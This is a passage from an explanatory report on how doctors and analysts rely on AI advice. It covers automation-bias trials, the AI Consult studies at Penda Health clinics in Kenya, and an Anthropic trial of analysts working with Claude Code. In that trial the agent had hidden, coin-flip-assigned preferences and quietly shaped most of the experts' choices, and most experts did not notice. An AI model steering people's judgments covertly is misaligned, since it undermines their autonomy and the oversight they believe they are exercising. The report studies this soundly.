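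In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers were less swayed by the AI's false findings than inexperienced ones. Inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it reported an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The study had only nine readers, so a few unusually careful ones could account for much of the difference. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with 11 experienced doctors they had little chance of detecting one.

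An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. In another mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Both effects are consistent with automation bias. A hospital could have radiologists read the images before the AI's marks appear.

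Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

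Bihorac describes one of these cases, a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not among the results the doctors had.

Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The recommendations contained errors in only half of their cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and doctors without it might have done even worse. But a hospital should not assume that staff who have taken such a course will catch the AI's mistakes.

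### Explanations and warnings

Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its answers, so that a doctor can see when its reasoning is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

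The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A doctor who understood the heatmap could have worked out that the model was responding to the patient's age.

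| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are from a baseline of 73.0% without AI. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that improvement could easily have been due to chance. The data are compatible with a true benefit of up to 7 points, but even that would not make up for the harm. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. For example, a busy doctor could see a bright patch over a rib without realising that the model has learned to recognise old age.

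In two other studies, simple explanations added little to the effect of AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and that adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explained advice influenced the drug doses chosen by 86 intensive care doctors no more than unexplained advice did. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions, so a hospital would learn little about the effect of an explanation feature by surveying its doctors.

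Warnings about particular cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

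The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over fully to ordinary errors, because researchers had inserted these mistakes into one model's answers and the other models had a good chance of spotting them. If all the models tend to make the same mistake, the traffic light may be green for a wrong answer. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together. The ratings probably accounted for most of the benefit, since an overall accuracy figure can't show which answers are wrong, and the heart-sound trial suggests that a flattering figure can do harm.

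### Doctors who could see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors correct their view of an AI once they see how patients fare. Its two online experiments had a total of 223 participants who said they were doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. Labels supposedly produced by an AI described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

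The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did nothing for either.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
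| Judged effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgment | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average participant withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and 3 of the others. Given how well the drug actually worked, this meant about five more missed recoveries among the "less sensitive" patients than among the others. In the second experiment, participants thought that a useless drug worked moderately well, and that it worked better for patients with the favourable label.

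Because participants followed the labels, they also saw little evidence that the labels were wrong. The average participant in the second experiment left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to see clearly that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. Similarly, if doctors order a biopsy only when an AI flags a scan, they will seldom discover the cancers it missed.

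The participants' decisions are partly defensible. They knew nothing about the disease, and doctors have good reason to follow an established classification until they have strong evidence against it. Vinas and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. That defence is weaker for the final ratings, when participants had seen 60 outcomes and still rated a useless drug at about half the maximum score or higher.

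The experiments don't show that AI advice is especially persuasive. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users, where the labels weren't presented as the work of an AI. In the experiments with AI, participants' treatment of patients wasn't predicted by their attitudes to AI or by how reliable they thought this one was. People may find it hard to ignore a label from any source that seems official.

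### Errors that nobody planted

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with the AI at least two weeks later. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Some of those errors came from distribution shift, because the researchers had trained the AI on only one of the three datasets the images came from.

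With the AI's help, the experts' average error in estimating the share of tumour cells fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But a doctor often needs to know only whether the share is above or below some threshold. Rosbach and colleagues used 25%, the share that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts followed the AI and moved their estimate from one side of that threshold to the other. These changes corrected 29 errors but turned 38 right answers into wrong ones.

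Rosbach and colleagues report that experts changed 38 answers from right to wrong after incorrect AI advice. They give this as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier studies from other specialties. The rate is not directly comparable with the much higher ones from mammography, because the denominators differ. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong at first. Among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, the rate must have been higher.

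Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes and some of the improvement in average error may have had other causes. Experts often give different estimates when they see the same image twice, and they may have improved with practice.

Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 points without it. Experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. More experienced experts gave it less weight, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to disregard good advice.

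### How much the high error rates matter

Most of these trials used scripted or altered advice, and all of them exposed doctors to far more errors than a hospital should tolerate.

| Trial | Source of the advice | How often it was flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Scripted verdicts | 10% of cases at first, 100% at the end |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Suggestions from a purported AI | 12 of 40 test cases |
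| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard models and deliberately biased ones | Biased model in 3 of 6 cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, with errors added | 3 of 6 cases |
| Vinas and colleagues | Scripted labels | Labels meaningless for every patient |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A working AI | Substantial errors on about half the images |

Such trials can show what happens when advice is wrong, but not how much harm an AI does overall, because that also depends on how often its advice is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, when predictions were shown without explanations, the standard model raised doctors' accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Doctors would lose about 4 points on average if half of the predictions they saw were biased, as in the trial, but would gain about 2 if 5% were. The gains and losses cancel out when about 20% of the predictions are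 biased.

A lower error rate might also make each error more dangerous, because a doctor whose AI has been right for months has less reason to check its advice closely than one who has just seen several bad recommendations. Doctors in practice may therefore get bad advice less often than doctors in the trials did, but be more likely to follow it.

The results also do not show that doctors are better off without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning by José Daniel Sánchez (2026), describes a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%.

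### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to judge whether human oversight has succeeded. One is whether doctors using the AI are more accurate than the AI alone, and the other is whether they are at least as accurate as doctors working unaided.

In the heart-sound trial, participants missed the first standard when the AI was working well. They scored 81%, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. In the other three blocks, they met that standard but scored below the unaided baseline. Whether they succeeded in each block therefore depends on the standard used.

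Each standard is too easy to meet in some circumstances. Almost anyone can beat an AI that is always wrong, so participants met the first standard in the last block despite getting 42% of the answers wrong. The second is easy to meet when the AI is excellent. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Oversight succeeded by the second standard, although the doctors missed most of the benefit the AI could have offered. This is under-reliance, which can be as harmful as over-reliance in a working clinic.

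A stricter test is whether doctors using the AI do at least as well as the doctors alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. That better score is the benchmark *R₀* in Guo and colleagues' framework. Participants in the heart-sound trial failed this test in every block.

The right standard depends on the decision a hospital faces. If it is considering an AI for doctors who now work alone, the AI should at least meet the second standard, because one that fails it leaves patients worse off than before. If the AI could reasonably make the decision itself, the first standard shows whether a doctor's check is worth having. The mammography results are poor by the first standard. The suggestions were right on 70% of the test cases, and only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point.

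Both standards also need to cover periods when the AI works and periods when it fails. Suppose the heart-sound AI always performed as it did in either the first block or the last. Giving people the final say would lower accuracy by about 9 points while the AI worked and raise it by 58 while it was broken. This human check would raise average accuracy only if the AI was broken more than about 13% of the time. No hospital should keep such a system running, so it would be better to detect the failure quickly and switch the AI off. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and a check that prevents a few disasters can be worthwhile even if it causes many small mistakes.

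### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Doctors can catch an AI's errors only if they can do the work without it, and that ability may decline with disuse. The best-known evidence is a 2025 observational study at several colonoscopy centres that had begun using an AI to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards.

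Sánchez classes this as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because the study compared two periods and something other than the AI may have changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier. If staff tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, those left for unaided colonoscopies would have had fewer adenomas. The study also can't show how long any loss of skill would last. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without regular access to the AI, then tested both groups unaided, would settle much of this.

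Even if the loss is real, the AI may still be worth using. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar AIs raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If doctors lose 6 percentage points when they work without the AI and gain 14 when they use it, detection improves overall as long as they use it in more than 30% of colonoscopies. With the smaller gain of about 9 points, the threshold is about 40%. These figures come from different hospitals, so they are only rough guides. The danger is greatest where the AI is available only some of the time, or where it fails without anyone noticing.

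How people use an AI may affect whether they keep or acquire a skill. Bihorac describes a trial with medical students in China in which one AI gave answers and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after access to the AIs ended, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had practised without any AI. The result rests on a single case, and more than a fifth of the students who entered the trial were not in the analysis. Experts who already have the skill may also respond differently from students. Still, the result suggests that keeping AI away from trainees is not necessarily the best way to teach them. Schlicker and colleagues think that recording a first answer may help doctors keep their skills, even though it did not make them more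 accurate in the heart-sound trial.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

A hospital can't learn how good its reviewers are from ordinary records alone. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and doctors catch 12 of them. If nobody discovers the other 8, the records will show that the doctors caught every known error. The rule for when review is worthwhile depends on the share of errors that reviewers correct (*d*) and the share of right answers they spoil (*f*), and an estimate of *d* from these records will be too high.

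The trials in this section avoided this problem because the researchers knew which advice was wrong. A hospital could do the same by mixing test cases into its doctors' daily work. These would be old cases with well-established diagnoses, some with wrong advice attached and others with right advice. The doctors should know that the hospital does this, but not which cases are tests. To avoid harm to patients, the software should reveal each test as soon as the doctor has answered, before anyone acts on the result.

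The wrong advice should resemble the AI's real errors, and ideally come from its past mistakes. A doctor who spots an invented muscle test may still miss an ordinary misreading of a scan. The hospital should also include cases in which the AI missed something, since radiologists appear to search less carefully when it flags nothing.

Test cases should be rare enough that they don't change how doctors behave, which makes measurement slow. If one case in 100 is a test with wrong advice, a doctor who reviews 50 cases a day will see 30 tests in 60 working days. If the doctor catches 18 of the 30, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. A department can get a useful figure much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, which is also less likely to make them feel individually examined.

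None of these trials tested seeding as a routine practice, so it is unclear whether it would also keep doctors more alert. A hospital can run a simpler version before it buys an AI. Bihorac recommends giving a doctor and the AI the same cases, recording each one's impression before sharing it with the other, and then looking at what happens when they disagree.

If the results show that doctors miss most errors of a certain kind, the hospital could send cases where such errors are likely to a second doctor who has not seen the AI's answer, so that the review is more independent. The hospital should be wary of penalising doctors only for the errors they miss, because they could improve their scores by rejecting more of the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. It also needs to count the good advice they reject.

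## Clinics in Kenya where good AI advice was often ignored

When researchers gave doctors wrong advice in experiments, many followed it. But in daily practice at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, researchers found that clinicians often ignored the AI's advice or acted on only part of it, even though the advice was mostly good.

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care at Penda. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda gave some of them a new version of a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes in the background. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a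 reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still leave the plan as it is.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool worked well. A clinician thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

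The previous version of the AI tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Some clinicians saved it for complex or unclear cases, which is risky because a clinician who mistakes a heart defect for a cold sees no reason to ask for advice. The new version checks every visit, but clinicians can still reject its advice.

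### Fewer errors, with active support

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The research team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Outside doctors then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

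In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates depend heavily on who rated the visits, since two doctors who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. For comparison, the software also checked the notes of clinicians who weren't shown the results. In the first month, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference.

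Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good and began a campaign to get clinicians to use them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and shared examples of useful alerts. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction with active support |
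|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues credit active support for the larger effect. The support probably helped, but the differences between the two periods in diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance, and Penda had also sped up the software during the first month. The fall in the left-in-red rate is clearer evidence that clinicians changed their behaviour.

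That rate measures compliance, not calibrated reliance. A clinician can improve it by doing whatever turns the light green, even when the model is wrong. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Following more red alerts would probably have helped on average, but many plans left in red had no serious error and many left in green had one.

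The clinicians' opinions of the tool would not have revealed the problem. They gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, and everyone with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care.

### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinicians could ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it. Agweyu and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial, and that two of the researchers held Penda stock options.

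The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm or serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group a patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
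|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

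| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in the trial. A few busy clinicians with high failure rates could have had the same effect. The researchers' estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 results are not independent of each other.

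The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but neither estimate shows a difference. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, with an interval of about 0.8 to 1.4 even before accounting for each clinician having treated many patients. The adjusted interval also includes 1. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but few readers would guess from this that the AI group had more failures. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which slightly overstates the evidence against a benefit. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If the true reduction was about a quarter, a trial of this size had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

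### Better notes

The tool did improve the notes. In the panel's review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high in the AI group for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes.

Some of this gain may come from fuller notes rather than better care, since clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The trial found no improvement in the correct use of antibiotics for patients with fever, or in how often patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

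One way to judge care separately from paperwork is to have another doctor examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), they used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate the plans health workers made with and without AI feedback.

### A review of 1,000 red alerts

The panel in Kenya also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts.

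| Question | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%; mostly 42.4%; neutral 4.0%; somewhat or clearly not 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%; partly 57.3%; not at all 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes 28.4%; no 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was good, but clinicians followed it fully in fewer than one case in five. They rejected it completely in only 232 cases. The panel called 716 decisions unjustified, so in at least 484 of those the clinician had followed at least some of the advice. If the panel approved every decision to follow advice fully, it must have objected to at least 84% of the decisions to follow it partly.

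Partial adoption could therefore be the larger problem. Suppose an alert tells a clinician to stop an unnecessary antibiotic, measure the patient's oxygen and arrange a follow-up visit. A clinician who only cancels the antibiotic has followed part of the advice but may still miss a dangerous lung infection. But skipping a minor step after doing the urgent ones may be sensible.

The review is good evidence of under-reliance in a working clinic, but it can't show how common under-reliance is across all visits. It covered only red alerts, which marked the problems the model rated most serious. It left out yellow alerts, like the one about the baby's heart, and errors the model missed. "Safe and appropriate" also doesn't mean that the model was right and the clinician was wrong. For example, a reminder to record a patient's temperature is appropriate even if the temperature turns out to be normal.

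Only 42 of the alerts contained advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, so the sample also provides little evidence of how well clinicians catch the model's mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined both problems for the earlier version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for advice. In 62% of these visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. In 362 visits, they kept a potentially harmful plan although the model had given helpful guidance.

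The safety study reports that clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice but 58% of harmful advice. A tendency to stick with the first plan would explain both figures more simply than a preference for bad advice. An audit of the most serious cases of harmful advice found that in many of them the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan.

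### Why clinicians didn't follow the advice

One possible cause is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them. Clinicians in the 2025 study complained of it. The tool produced about 7.5 responses per visit, including green ones. At first, about 45% of visits in the AI group began with a red response on some part of the record.

Penda had tried to prevent this. In early tests, missing details in a patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so the team made the threshold more lenient. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing.

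Alert fatigue probably explains some of the ignored alerts but is unlikely to be the main cause. Clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the red alerts in the review. Most of the advice was sound, whereas most of the sepsis model's alerts were false. The left-in-red rate fell by about half under active support, even though the pop-ups continued.

Penda also found that clinicians were reluctant to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was too late for an alert to help. Others may not have seen the alerts. Early in the 2025 study, the tool produced several red alerts for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who later died. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

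Local constraints are harder to assess. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the earlier version sometimes recommended drugs not sold in Kenya or tests their clinics did not usually offer. But the physicians in the safety study found that 99% of the responses fitted local guidelines. Even a few unusable suggestions can make clinicians doubt the rest, and Penda later added more local guidance to the model's instructions.

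Cost and stock shortages can also make good advice impossible to follow. Patients paid cash in about 44% of the visits in the 2025 study, and some may have declined a recommended test because they could not afford it. If the clinician didn't record that reason, the model could not take it into account and the panel could not count it as a justification. The published results of the alert review do not include clinicians' reasons, so they do not show how many of the 716 "unjustified" decisions were due to cost or stock.

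The panel also had advantages over the clinicians. Its members were fully trained family physicians with at least ten years' experience, and they judged each decision with the model's advice in front of them, which made omissions much easier to see. The clinicians had a patient waiting and, on average, about 11 minutes for the whole visit. But the clinicians had also seen the advice and, unlike the panel, could examine the patient. Hindsight may have inflated the 71.6% figure, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

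### From good advice to better outcomes

The trial might not have found a benefit even if clinicians had followed all the good advice. Denniston, one of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many problems in primary care get better on their own. A patient with a cold will usually recover whether or not the clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but the trial would have recorded the same result with or without the treatment.

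Advice prevents a treatment failure only if the failure is preventable, the model spots the problem in time, the clinician acts and the action works. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and better care could prevent 10 of those failures. The model gives useful advice in time for six of the 10, and clinicians act on it well enough to prevent the failure in 40% of those six cases. The tool then prevents 2.4 failures per 1,000 patients, which lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.8%.

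Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a change that small would take about 150,000 patients. Mateen, another of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of about 139,000 for a trial that could detect a meaningful difference. If clinicians in the example acted on all six useful warnings, the failure rate would fall to 1.4%, but a trial the size of the Kenyan one would still miss the improvement more than half the time.

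The control group may also have been better than clinicians who had never used the tool, because the earlier version had been available across the network since February 2024. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a red response fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the new version, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If some of them were in the trial's control group, they would have kept what they had learned, making the difference between the groups smaller.

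A small benefit could still be worth paying for. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, the model costs about $8 per failure prevented, not counting software, training and coaching.

Penda could find out more cheaply why clinicians don't use good advice by having the software ask for a reason whenever a clinician leaves an alert in red. The clinician could answer with one tap: the drug is out of stock, the patient declined, the advice is wrong or the patient has already left. A senior clinician could then review a sample of these cases and speak to the clinician or patient where the notes are unclear. If most reasons involve cost or stock, more coaching will not help much. If most are disagreements in which the model turns out to be right, Penda could require a second opinion before a clinician overrides the most serious alerts.

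## Data analysts who adopted an AI agent's preferences

In Kenya, a panel of physicians could judge whether the AI's advice was good. Many expert decisions are harder to grade because they have several defensible answers. An analyst can reasonably measure farms' productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per dollar spent. If an AI suggests harvest per hectare and the analyst accepts, nobody can call that over-reliance, because the suggestion was not wrong.

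Analysts' choices of method can affect the result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later analysis found that the researchers' prior views were associated with the methods they chose and the conclusions they reported.

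Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. The usual measures of reliance can't test this because they need a correct answer. But researchers can randomly assign an agent a preference and see whether people's choices follow it.

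### A preference set by coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to estimate the effect of an action. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farm cooperative. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

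The task included four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how farms' productivity changed (difference-in-differences) |
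| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

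An invented example shows how much one of these decisions can matter. Suppose farms that use the service harvest 6% more per hectare but also spend 5% more per hectare. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, which easily meets the board's target, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1%, which falls short. Both calculations are correct. The better measure depends on whether the cooperative is shorter of land or money, which an analyst can't tell from the harvest data.

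### How often the coin decided

Participants chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This means they chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

The 72-point figure is easier to interpret. If nobody picked an option to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. On the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice either way, and about half of those happened to match the agent's preference.

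When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. That rate was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed.

The agent's preference had less direct effect on the final recommendation, at an estimated 17 points, and the effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Participants may also have been more willing to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but that 23-point difference could be due to chance too.

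These weaker results offer little reassurance. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned to the agent on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time participants made a recommendation, their earlier choices had largely determined whether the estimate met the board's target. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would miss most of the agent's influence.

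The participants' explanations would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what they did. Those who always took the agent's side were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

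The analysts who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily being dishonest. People asked why they chose a measure usually give a reason without saying where they heard it. Professionals may also fail to notice what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

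Records of who made each decision have a similar weakness, because a transcript can't show what the person would have chosen after different advice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take. That is compatible with the trial's results, since an analyst who accepts the agent's suggested measure may well count as having made the decision.

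### Persuasion or deference

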